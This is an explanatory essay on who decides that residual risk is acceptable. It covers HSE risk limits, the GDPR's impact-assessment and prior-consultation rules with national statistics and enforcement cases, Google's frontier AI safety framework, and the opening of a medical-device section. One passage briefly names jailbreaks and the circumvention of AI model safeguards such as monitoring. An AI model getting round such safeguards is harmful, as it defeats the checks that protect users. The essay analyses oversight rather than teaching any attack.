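# Who decides that residual risk is acceptable when developers grade their own mitigations

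## What is residual risk, and what has to be decided before it is called acceptable?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures to reduce it. The driver of a car with good brakes, seat belts and airbags can still die in a crash. Since safeguards rarely remove all danger, anyone who runs a hazardous activity or sells a hazardous product has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

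In some fields, a public authority makes that judgement. In others, the organisation that creates the risk also estimates it, rates its own safeguards and declares the result acceptable. European data protection law, European medical device regulation and the safety policies of frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable AI models) all rely on the organisation's own judgement, though they differ in where an outsider can intervene.

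### The vocabulary

A garden swimming pool illustrates the main terms. Inherent risk is the risk an activity or product poses without any safeguards. For the pool, it is the chance that the family's toddler drowns this year with no fence, no cover and nobody watching. Nobody runs a pool that way, so the figure has to be estimated for a hypothetical case. *Inherently Confusing*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, notes that some practitioners include existing controls in the "inherent" figure, which makes the starting point look lower than it would with no controls.

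A mitigation, or safeguard, is a measure meant to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. A fence around a swimming pool makes drowning less likely, and a parent who knows how to resuscitate a child makes an accident less likely to be fatal. Residual risk is the risk that remains after such measures are in place. A fenced pool still has some, because someone will eventually prop the gate open. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, uses the same definition, and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, separates the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. Pool builders who assume that parents will always shut the gate are counting a safeguard that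 the parents have to operate as their own.

An acceptance criterion is the standard someone uses to judge whether residual risk is acceptable. The parents might choose "no more dangerous than the road outside".

In AI policy, a capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger mitigations. In the pool example, the threshold is the day the child can reach the latch. The family then needs a better lock, but they can't work out from the child's height how much risk of drowning to accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes capability thresholds from what it calls risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed.

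Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google deems it acceptable and does not need to grade its safeguards against those risks. If a model does reach one, Google still has to decide whether the mitigations have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level", and the capability level does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

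### Six decisions inside one verdict

"The residual risk is acceptable" sounds like a single finding. It rests on at least six decisions:

1. Setting the acceptance criterion: how much risk is too much?
2. Estimating the inherent risk: how bad would things be with no safeguards?
3. Grading the mitigations: how much of that risk do they remove?
4. Comparing the residual risk with the criterion.
5. Calling in an outsider, or choosing not to, and settling what power the outsider has. An external review yields an opinion that cannot block anything. An external sign-off is a decision without which the developer may not proceed.
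6. Authorising the activity.

Different people can hold each of these. Campos and colleagues point out that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration rather than aircraft makers sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, at less than one per billion flight hours.

British regulation of chemical plants divides the work more fully between operator and regulator. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes limits on tolerable risk. The operator of a large site writes a safety report that estimates the dangers and describes its safeguards. It must adopt any reasonable further measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, the operator did most of the analysis, and a team of HSE's own assessors then decided collectively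 whether it had made its case.

Sometimes the judgement goes up to ministers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* recounts that Parliament discussed the reports on the risk that industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames posed to the surrounding population, and that ministers deemed the risk just tolerable after improvements.

Google's framework also has separate stages for inherent risk, mitigation, residual risk and acceptance, but the company is responsible for all of them. It defines the capability levels, runs the tests and assesses the safeguards, with outside experts "as needed". Before an external release, an internal "governance function" determines whether the residual risk is acceptable.

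The decision to authorise an activity can also differ from the result of comparing its risk with the criteria. HSE normally rules out any activity whose risk falls in its unacceptable region, but it allows one to continue for "exceptional reasons". A company can also shelve a product that has met every criterion.

### How the grade settles the verdict

The following example is illustrative, with invented figures. An activity carries an inherent risk of 2% a year, meaning a 2% chance that one specified harm occurs within the year. The acceptance criterion is 0.1% a year. If effectiveness means the share of the inherent risk that the safeguards remove, then:

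residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness)

If the assessor grades the safeguards 99% effective, the residual risk is 2% × 0.01, or 0.02%. That is a fifth of the limit, so the activity passes. If the assessor grades the same safeguards 90% effective, the residual risk is 2% × 0.10, or 0.2%. That is twice the limit, so the activity fails. The hazard and the criterion are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome is due entirely to the assessor's grade.

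Ten times as much risk remains if a mitigation is 90% effective as if it is 99% effective, so experts who differ by only nine percentage points can reach very different estimates of residual risk. A generous grade can also hide errors in other estimates. At 99%, the activity would still pass even if the inherent risk were almost five times the estimate, or close to 10% a year.

The break-even grade here is 95%, because 2% × 0.05 is 0.1%. Campos and colleagues propose one measurable threshold for the danger and another for the strength of the controls. They argue that, in general, once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the danger and the controls, the third follows. An operator that goes ahead with safeguards that are actually 90% effective has therefore accepted a risk of 0.2% in practice, whatever limit is in its written policy.

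Testing can help show whether the right grade is 99% or 90%, but it takes more trials than intuition suggests. A safeguard that fails one time in ten will pass all ten of ten independent trials about 35% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 trials in a row without a failure, and to claim that it is below 1%, the tester needs 299.

Using those numbers also means assuming that the trials resemble real use, which is often the weaker assumption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Framing Risk* (2023) that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Partly for this reason, ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Experience has shown that even well-designed guards can fail and that users may ignore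 instructions. For a pool, the most dependable measure is filling it in, followed by fencing it and then putting up a warning sign.

Many of the safeguards that Google lists for released models look more like guards than safe design: monitoring, account moderation, and finding and patching "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Google's assessors may therefore consider how likely someone is to circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. This is sensible, but the grade still depends heavily on judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

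### How much remains, and how much is tolerable

How much risk remains is a factual question, even when nobody can answer it precisely. The safeguards in the example stop some specific share of the harm, and an assessor who says 99% when the true share is 90% is wrong. How much risk is tolerable, and for whom, is a question of values, so no amount of testing could show that 0.1% is the right limit.

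HSE's limits illustrate this. For a risk of death, HSE sets the boundary of the tolerable at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, which is the 0.1% used in the example. For members of the public who are put at risk for the sake of society at large, the boundary is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%. If the harm in the example is the death of an exposed person, the favourable grade of 99% leaves a residual risk of 0.02%, which is within the limit for someone who works at the plant but above the limit for someone who lives next door. The risk is the same in both cases, but the limits differ because they reflect a judgement about what someone may impose on whom.

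HSE describes limits like these as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation that reflects the "value preferences of stakeholders". It calls its figures guidelines and says that they "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. An operator whose risk falls between the limit and a "broadly acceptable" level of about one in a million a year still has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE therefore separates "tolerable" from "broadly acceptable", while ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

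People disagree about whose values should count. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by reference to "the current values of society". Likewise, in Open University teaching material, scientists measure risk and society as a whole decides what is tolerable, with no group privileged by right. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield similarly wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

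NIST's guidance on AI risk defines risk tolerance as the organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", and prescribes no level of tolerance. That definition suits a firm risking its own money better than one whose decisions could harm other people, and NIST itself observes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities".

The people who bear a risk are often not the people who grade it. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, treats who should evaluate risk as one of the field's main ethical issues, and notes that risks to society tend to be imposed involuntarily, unlike personal risks such as a fatty diet. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes sorting everyone concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and looking for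 ethically problematic combinations. A developer that profits from a product and declares its remaining risk acceptable is both beneficiary and decision-maker, while much of the exposure may fall on people who are neither.

In practice the two questions overlap, because someone has to choose which harms to count and over whom to average them, and those choices shape the "factual" estimate. HSE reports that in the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas use, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million, well within the broadly acceptable region. The average hid the higher risk to tenants whose landlords skipped cheap safety checks on heaters. HSE stepped up enforcement to protect these tenants despite the low national figure.

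### Three ways of dividing the decisions

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, reducing and accepting severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. Anthropic describes its own as voluntary. Under a framework like Google's, the company makes the final decision on whether to accept a risk.

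Medical device manufacturers work to an international standard, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), which requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level. If a manufacturer uses the standard to show that it conforms with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, its criteria must meet the Regulation's safety requirements. For many devices, a notified body also carries out an assessment before sale. Notified bodies are private certifiers that EU states designate and manufacturers pay.

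In data protection, the risks are to people whose personal data an organisation wants to use. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to process the data is called the controller. Before a risky project, the controller writes a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which covers both the dangers and its own safeguards. The controller itself judges whether the residual risk is high. If it is, Article 36 obliges the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting (prior consultation). If the threshold for high risk were 0.1%, a controller with the figures from the illustrative example would have to consult the authority if it graded its safeguards at 90%, but not if it graded them at 99%.

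## How does data protection law let organisations judge their own remaining risk?

Article 35 of the GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the rules on DPIAs. Article 36 covers prior consultation with the data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR.

### Writing the assessment

A controller must write a DPIA before it starts any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Three kinds of processing always qualify:

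- automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions about them
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

Each national authority must also publish a list of other kinds of processing that need a DPIA, and may publish a list of kinds that don't. Outside those lists, the controller judges for itself whether high risk is likely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, offers a form for this. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) includes nine warning signs for the controller to tick, such as vulnerable people, new technology and combined datasets.

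Article 35(7) sets the minimum contents. The controller has to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and list the measures that will address those risks. The article does not prescribe a scale for the risks or a method for grading the measures. The EDPB's *Explainer* (2026) to the template also leaves the method to the controller. It notes that most methods multiply likelihood by severity, often on scales of two to five levels, and it asks the controller to state its own "risk acceptance levels". It warns that a very severe harm may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely, but otherwise the controller sets the acceptance criterion, estimates the risk, grades the mitigations and compares the result with the criterion.

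Some people can object before the DPIA is approved, but they cannot block the project. Many controllers have a data protection officer (DPO), an adviser whom the controller may not instruct on how to do the job or dismiss for doing it. A controller that has a DPO must seek the DPO's advice on the DPIA, and the template has fields for that advice and the controller's response. "Where appropriate", the controller must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use. According to the EDPB, a "responsible official" such as the chief executive formally approves the DPIA. The template ends with four possible decisions: abandon the processing, approve it, approve it on conditions, or consult the authority.

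Article 35 doesn't oblige the controller to publish the DPIA or send it to anyone, so the document can stay in the controller's files unless the authority asks for it.

### Two readings of Article 36(1)

Under Article 36(1), the controller must consult the authority if the DPIA indicates that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures taken by the controller" to reduce it. Taken literally, that is a test of inherent risk, so the controller would have to consult however effective its measures were. Since a DPIA is mandatory only where high risk is likely, nearly every controller that had to write one would also have to consult.

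The GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, point to a different test, based on residual risk. Recital 84 calls for consultation with the regulator when the controller cannot mitigate a high risk by appropriate measures, given the available technology and the cost. Recital 94 starts from the risk without safeguards, as Article 36(1) does, but adds the condition that the controller must be "of the opinion" that it cannot mitigate the risk by reasonable means. Under this test, a controller that thinks its safeguards are good enough does not need to consult the regulator.

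Regulators use the second test. Ireland's Data Protection Commission repeats the words of Article 36(1) in *Prior Consultation*, then explains that "in practical terms" they apply where high residual risks remain. Greece's authority, the HDPA, cites the two recitals for the same view. In the EDPB template, the consultation box is for a controller that cannot find sufficient measures and "does not wish to abandon the processing".

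Two arguments support the literal reading. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from the binding text. Article 36(2) also provides for cases in which the controller has "insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk". A controller that has overlooked a risk won't report it as high, so the phrase fits better if authorities also see plans that controllers consider safe. This second argument isn't conclusive, because a controller that consults about one risk may have missed another. But the literal reading would make the second condition in recital 94 pointless and would send the authorities a great many well-protected projects. A controller can expect its regulator to apply the residual-risk test.

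A controller that fills in the EDPB's form cannot easily apply the literal test in Article 36(1), which concerns the risk without any safeguards, because the form has no line for that risk. The EDPB defines inherent risk as the level that the controller assigns "assuming the baseline or initial set of planned measures", and residual risk as what remains after any additional measures. Risktec noted the same habit of counting existing controls in the "inherent" figure.

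Under the second reading, outside scrutiny depends on the controller's own grade. Authorities receive an assessment by this route only if the controller has declared its own safeguards inadequate. The route therefore misses assessments in which a controller has overrated its safeguards, which are the ones a second opinion would change most.

Under Article 36(5) of the GDPR, a member state may require controllers to consult the data protection authority and obtain its authorisation before they process data for a task in the public interest, however those controllers rate their own remaining risk. According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Irish regulations can also make consultation mandatory for particular types of processing.

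### One plan, graded twice

The following example and its scales are invented, but the steps are those of the EDPB template. A bus company wants to point a camera at each of its 4,000 drivers. Software would flag drivers as drowsy if their eyelids droop, and the company would take them off their next shift without pay. The plan involves systematic monitoring, new technology and employees who can't easily refuse, so the company writes a DPIA.

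One of the risks is that the software flags a driver who is wide awake but has hay fever, and the driver loses a day's pay. The company expects 400 such mistakes a year. It gives the harm a severity of 3 out of 4. For likelihood it uses this scale:

- 1: up to 5 wrongful suspensions a year
- 2: 6 to 50
- 3: 51 to 200
- 4: more than 200

The company multiplies the two scores and treats 9 or more as high. The initial plan scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the company adds a safeguard by requiring a depot manager to watch the video clip before suspending anyone. The company now has to estimate what share of the mistakes the managers will catch.

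| | Review graded 90% effective | Review graded 70% effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions a year | 400 × 0.10 = 40 | 400 × 0.30 = 120 |
| Likelihood score | 2 | 3 |
| Severity score | 3 | 3 |
| Residual risk | 6, acceptable | 9, high |
| Decision | Approve | Consult the authority before going ahead |
| Does the authority hear of the plan? | No | Yes |

The cameras, the drivers and the managers are the same in both columns. The company has no record of how well managers review these clips, because none has done it yet. A manager with thirty clips to clear before the first buses leave may well agree with the software more often than the company hopes. The DPO can write in the DPIA that 90% is a guess, and the company can record that advice and still approve the plan. If the true figure is 70%, drivers will lose 80 more shifts a year than the DPIA predicts. The authority may still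 find out from a driver's complaint, but by then some drivers will have lost pay.

The company could also grade the review at 70% and avoid consultation by changing its scale. If "high" had started at 10 instead of 9, the second version would have passed too. The template requires the company to explain its acceptance levels, but nobody outside the company has to agree to them.

### What the authority can do

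Suppose the company settles on 70% and still wants the cameras. It sends the authority its DPIA, along with the purposes of the processing, the safeguards and the DPO's contact details. In Greece, the HDPA would also require the company to explain in detail why it can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level and why the processing is necessary despite the risk.

If the authority thinks the plan would infringe the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks under Article 36(2) to send written advice. It can extend that by six weeks for a complex plan, but must tell the controller within a month of receiving the request for consultation. It can also pause the deadline while it waits for information it has asked for.

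The authority can do more than advise. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can demand information, issue a warning, order the controller to change the processing, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. It could tell the bus company to leave the cameras switched off.

The prior consultation rule in Article 36(1) requires the controller to consult the authority, but not to obtain its approval. If the authority does not reply within the eight weeks, its silence does not count as approval, because recital 94 preserves its power to step in later. Consultation therefore falls between external review and external sign-off, because the authority gives an opinion and can follow it with a ban. A controller needs sign-off only where national law requires authorisation under Article 36(5).

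The maximum fine for failing to consult is €10 million or, for a company, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 83(4) sets the same maximum for failing to carry out a DPIA. The maximum for defying a ban is €20 million or 4% of turnover.

The authority would struggle to fine the bus company for failing to consult if the company had graded the review at 90%. It would first have to learn about the cameras and then show that the grade was wrong. The company could still reply that Article 36(1) depends on what the DPIA "indicates", and that its DPIA indicated an acceptable risk. The authority might do better to argue that the assessment was inadequate under Article 35.

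### Reform in the EU, and the position in the UK

As of early December 2026, the duties in Articles 35 and 36 have not changed since the EU adopted them in 2016. Most recent activity concerns the forms, lists and methods that controllers use.

The EDPB published its draft template in April 2026 and consulted on it until 9 June. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB Publishes Draft DPIA Template For Public Consultation* (2026), using the template is voluntary and does not alter existing obligations. The firm expects national authorities to align their own templates with it after the consultation.

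The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would go further. It would replace the national lists of processing that does and doesn't need a DPIA with EU-wide lists, and introduce a common template and methodology. The EU institutions disagree about who should control them. Under the Commission's proposal, the EDPB would draft them and the Commission would revise and adopt them. Under a June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the EDPB would establish and publish them itself, and the Commission could then adopt the template in a legal act. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* calls common DPIA templates and lists "positive", and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, agrees. Both bodies want the EDPB to be in charge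 of the templates and lists, according to the legal news site Lexgo.

The June draft amends Article 35 but not Article 36, so the puzzle in Article 36(1) would remain. If a common methodology fixed the level at which a risk counts as high, the bus company could no longer raise that level from 9 to 10, but it would still judge for itself whether its managers catch 90% of the mistakes or 70%.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Two weeks earlier, Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the camps in Parliament were far apart. In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its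 largest group, the EPP, was divided.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, including the duties to write DPIAs and consult on high residual risk. An earlier government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have made consultation optional, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed other parts of UK data protection law but left both duties in place, so the main differences from EU law are minor. A British controller consults the UK's own regulator, the maximum fine for failing to do so is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and neither the EDPB's template nor the Digital Omnibus applies to processing that falls only under UK law.

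## How often do organisations report that high risk remains?

Organisations rarely tell a data protection authority that high risk remains after their safeguards. Spain has about 49 million people, but its authority, the AEPD, received only 20 requests for prior consultation in 2025. Eleven did not meet the legal conditions, according to the AEPD's annual report, *Memoria Anual 2025*, and the authority answered the other nine.

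Such a low number could mean that safeguards nearly always work, or that controllers overrate them and so see no need to consult. The authority cannot determine which explanation is right from the number of requests.

### Requests since 2018

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. In 2020 the Polish data protection portal GDPR.pl asked supervisory authorities in Europe how many requests for prior consultation they had received so far. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) published the replies that October in *The requests for prior consultation*. The rates below use each country's 2020 population.

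| Country | Requests by October 2020 | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 16 |
| Iceland | 5 | 14 |
| Croatia | 35 | 9 |
| Sweden | 30 | 2.9 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2.6 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.15 |
| Germany | 1 | 0.01 |
| Poland | 0 valid | 0 |

These countries all applied the same article, yet Finland's rate was more than five times that of neighbouring Sweden and about a hundred times the UK's. Safeguards can't plausibly differ that much between these countries, so the number of requests must depend heavily on something other than how much risk remains.

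Part of the spread may come from the survey itself, which covers only the authorities that replied. Germany has separate authorities for its federal states, and Osiej and Czarnecki do not say how many of them answered, so the single German request may be an undercount. They also took each authority's figure as given. An authority that logs every letter headed "prior consultation" will report more requests than one that counts only those that qualify.

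Poland's authority did exclude them. The first request it received, in October 2018, had a faulty power of attorney and lacked some of the required contents, so the authority gave no advice. A few other letters had the right title, but their senders only asked for the authority's view on how to handle personal data in a specific situation.

More recent figures are also low. IMY's *Årsredovisning 2025*, the annual report of Sweden's authority, lists 16 requests in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, or between 1.1 and 1.5 per million people a year. The 30 requests Sweden had reported by 2020 arrived over a little more than two years, or about 13 a year. Swedish organisations therefore consulted at about the same rate in both periods, with no visible effect from the spread of generative AI in between.

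The British figures look similar. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had received ten requests by the time of the survey, or roughly four a year. In response to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2023) reported four consultations in the financial year 2022/23 in which the controller could not mitigate a high risk, one for every 17 million people.

Spain's 20 requests in 2025 equal 0.4 per million people, or 0.2 counting only the nine that the AEPD answered. The true figure may be slightly higher, because regional authorities supervise public bodies in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia.

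Nearly half of Sweden's 13 requests in 2025 concerned law enforcement, where the duty to consult is wider. Under the EU's separate directive on police and criminal justice data, a type of processing can require consultation because it is risky in itself, for instance because it uses new technology. A small number of agencies filed about six requests, while all of Sweden's companies, hospitals, schools and councils together filed about seven. Police work may be riskier, but the split would also make sense if organisations consult more when the duty depends less on their opinion of their own safeguards.

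### The missing denominator

Calculating how often controllers find high residual risk would require dividing the number of requests by the number of DPIAs. Authorities know how many requests they receive, but nobody knows how many DPIAs there are, because controllers can keep them in their own files. A rate per million people shows only how many requests an authority receives relative to the population.

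By the end of 2025, 126,176 organisations had told the Spanish authority, the AEPD, who their data protection officer was. The AEPD answered one consultation for every 14,000 of them. This is only a rough guide to scale, not a consultation rate, because some of these organisations never need a DPIA and a large hospital group may write dozens.

If one in ten of them wrote a single DPIA that year, Spain would have produced about 12,600, and the nine answered consultations would be 0.07% of the total. If only one in a hundred did, the share would be 0.7%. Both rates are invented, but even at the lower one, more than 99% of assessments would have ended with the controller being satisfied with its own safeguards, giving up the plan, or ignoring its duty to consult.

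Use of the AEPD's online tools also suggests that assessments run into the thousands. One tool helps controllers identify risk factors, find out whether they need a DPIA and manage the residual risk. Users opened it 22,858 times in 2025, counting only from a technical update in May. Many visits will have come from students, consultants and people who closed the page straight away, so the figure can't serve as a denominator either.

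### What could explain so few requests?

Some controllers misunderstand the procedure. Of the 11 Spanish requests that did not qualify, the AEPD rejected three and redirected eight to the helpdesk it runs for the public and data protection officers. Even in the consultations it answered, it found controllers confusing legal compliance with risk management. Others wanted the AEPD to validate their DPIA in advance, or to advise them on their legal basis for using the data.

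Osiej and Czarnecki make a related mistake. They call the authority's reply "binding" and argue that getting one in effect removes the risk of a later finding against the controller, but the authority can still intervene afterwards.

The Polish authority found controllers confusing the formal procedure with an ordinary enquiry. This confusion adds requests, so it makes the raw counts too high. It suggests that some controllers don't know the rules well, but misunderstanding can explain low counts only if many others don't know they should consult, or think the duty applies to someone else. The authority also described the situation that triggers the duty as "exceptional", so it never expected many requests.

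Osiej and Czarnecki report from their own practice that Polish managers were reluctant to contact the authority because it seemed increasingly willing to impose fines. They also compared the numbers of requests and fines across countries and saw some sign of a link. Finland had 90 requests and five fines, while Germany had one request and 26 fines. They conceded that they had too little data to establish a cause.

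The comparison uses national totals, and large countries tend to impose more fines regardless of what their controllers fear. Adjusting for population reverses the pattern.

| Country | Fines by October 2020 | Fines per million people | Requests per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 2 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Latvia | 2 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Finland | 5 | 0.9 | 16 |
| Germany | 26 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Poland | 9 | 0.2 | 0 |
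| United Kingdom | 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The three countries with the most fines per head also had the most requests per head. If fear of fines were the main reason organisations stay silent, one would expect fewer requests where fines are more common. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers only six countries and a few dozen fines, and those three countries are the smallest of the six, so a single case changes their rates a lot.

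Figures for 2025 fit the fear explanation better. The accountancy and consulting firm BDO, drawing on the AEPD's annual report, counts 325 Spanish cases that ended in a fine. Sweden's IMY closed 496 supervision cases that year and issued fines in three. Sweden issued far fewer fines and had three times as many consultation requests per head as Spain. The evidence on fines is mixed, and all of it compares countries rather than the controllers who decided whether to consult.

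Organisations do contact the same regulators about other problems. In 2025, controllers notified regulators of 12,276 personal data breaches in Sweden and 2,765 in Spain. Attacks on a few suppliers with many customers inflated the Swedish total, but Sweden already had 5,961 notifications in 2023, compared with 16 consultations.

Breach notifications are an imperfect comparison. Controllers judge for themselves whether they must notify a breach or consult the regulator, but any likely risk to people is enough to require notification, while consultation requires a high risk. A breach has also already happened, and may become public whatever the controller does. The AEPD treats notification as evidence of diligence, and it passed on only 11 of its 2,765 notifications for further investigation. Fear of the regulator evidently doesn't stop thousands of organisations from reporting breaches, but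 they may still hesitate to tell it that a project they want to start is dangerous.

Consulting also delays a project. In Sweden the average case took 77 days in 2025 and 102 days in 2024, although IMY met the legal deadline in every case. A controller that scores its safeguards slightly higher avoids a wait of two or three months and doesn't have to give the regulator a detailed account of its riskiest project. If fear and delay reduce the number of requests, they may do so by leading controllers to underrate the remaining risk.

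Other controllers may abandon or redesign a risky plan, as the GDPR's drafters presumably hoped. Plans that never go ahead don't appear in the statistics, so the counts can't show whether this happens. Authorities may also learn of some problems through other channels. Ireland's Data Protection Commission welcomes advance notice from controllers that expect to consult, and IMY runs a regulatory sandbox, where organisations can test an idea against the data protection rules with the authority's help.

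The remaining two explanations, which matter most here, are that safeguards usually work or that controllers usually overestimate how well they work. Either would produce low counts everywhere, but wouldn't readily explain why Finland had a hundred times as many requests per head as the UK. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to reopen the assessments and check the grades.

Outsiders can't examine even the plans that controllers did submit. The ICO withheld the titles and contents of its four consultations from 2022/23, citing a law that makes it a crime for its staff to disclose such information without lawful authority. In June 2025 it refused to release the DPIAs submitted for consultation since 2019, according to its notice of the request and outcome, *IC-389613-Y3P2* (2025).

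### When an authority looked afterwards

Authorities have examined some assessments after the project had started. In August 2019 Sweden's authority, then called Datainspektionen, fined the school board of the northern municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor. One of the board's upper secondary schools had used facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The board had written a risk assessment and relied on the pupils' consent.

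The authority held that pupils depend on their school too much for that consent to be valid. It also found that the board had not properly assessed the risks to the pupils or whether the trial was proportionate. The school was filming children in their everyday surroundings and processing their biometric data, and the authority concluded that the board should have consulted it before starting. The board had not done so because it had not concluded that high risk remained.

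Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, assessed the risks of My AI, a chatbot built into the app, before launching it in the UK in early 2023. In October 2023 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. It provisionally found that the assessment had not adequately covered the risks of generative AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17.

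Snap then carried out a more thorough review, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without enforcement action. Outside pressure evidently improved the assessment, but teenagers had been using the chatbot for months by the time the assessment satisfied the regulator. Because the October finding was provisional, the case is weaker evidence than the Swedish fine that a controller had underrated its risk.

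Danish and Dutch authorities dealt with Google Workspace, a package of email, documents and storage, in opposite ways. Danish schools gave pupils Workspace accounts and Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's software. After a father complained about his child's school account in Helsingør, a town north of Copenhagen, the Danish authority, Datatilsynet, ordered the municipality in September 2021 to assess the risks. It found the assessment inadequate, and in July 2022 it banned the municipality from processing personal data with Workspace.

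Datatilsynet suspended the ban that September to give the municipality time to fix the problems. In January 2024, more than four years after the father's complaint, it extended the case to 53 municipalities and ordered them to make their use of the software lawful. It found that they had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google for some of the company's own purposes, such as developing its products.

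The Dutch government and education bodies commissioned DPIAs of Google Workspace themselves. The assessors found that high risks remained even after negotiations with Google, partly because the company kept too much freedom to decide what to do with usage data. The Dutch side took the matter to the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which in 2021 advised schools and universities to stop using the software unless the risks were resolved before the new school year. That July, the responsible ministers announced that Google had agreed to tighter contractual limits and promised technical changes.

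The duty to consult worked in this case. A controller declared that its safeguards were not enough, an authority supported it, and the supplier gave way. The consultation was not really "prior", since many Dutch schools were already using the software. The Dutch bodies were also grading a product they were buying, so they had less to lose from a bad grade than Google would have had, and a finding of high risk strengthened their position in the negotiations.

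Fines for poor assessments can now be large. BDO reports that the AEPD's biggest fine of 2025, just over €10 million, went to the airport operator AENA for infringing Article 35. BDO sees the decision as a sign that the authority increasingly enforces duties that apply before anything goes wrong, not only those that follow a security incident.

These cases don't show how often controllers underrate risk. Authorities usually investigate because someone has complained, a newspaper has run a story, or the technology is new and involves children, and each of these makes them more likely to find a bad assessment. They also have little reason to publish a decision about a sound DPIA. Five well-known cases are compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in two. To estimate the rate, an authority would have to select DPIAs at random and regrade the safeguards itself.

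## Who judges the remaining risk of a medical device?

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the type of device determines whether an outsider examines the manufacturer's work. For every device above the lowest risk class, such as a heart valve, a notified body (an outside certifier) has to take part before sale, however small the manufacturer thinks the remaining risk is. By contrast, a company that processes personal data can avoid consulting its regulator by rating its own safeguards as sufficient.

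The manufacturer still makes the first judgement, using criteria that it sets itself.

### From policy to verdict under ISO 14971

Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable. ISO reviewed and confirmed this edition in March 2025, according to *ISO 14971:2019* in Genorma's standards catalogue.

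Manufacturers also had a large part in writing it. The convener of the international working group, Jos van Vroonhoven, works for Philips. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) lists the members of the American working group, who were mainly manufacturers and consultants. One co-chair came from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, but the group included no patient organisation.

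An insulin pump shows how the process works (the figures are invented). A company plans to sell a pump that delivers insulin under the skin day and night. If it delivers too much, the wearer's blood sugar can fall far enough to cause a seizure, possibly while everyone in the house is asleep.

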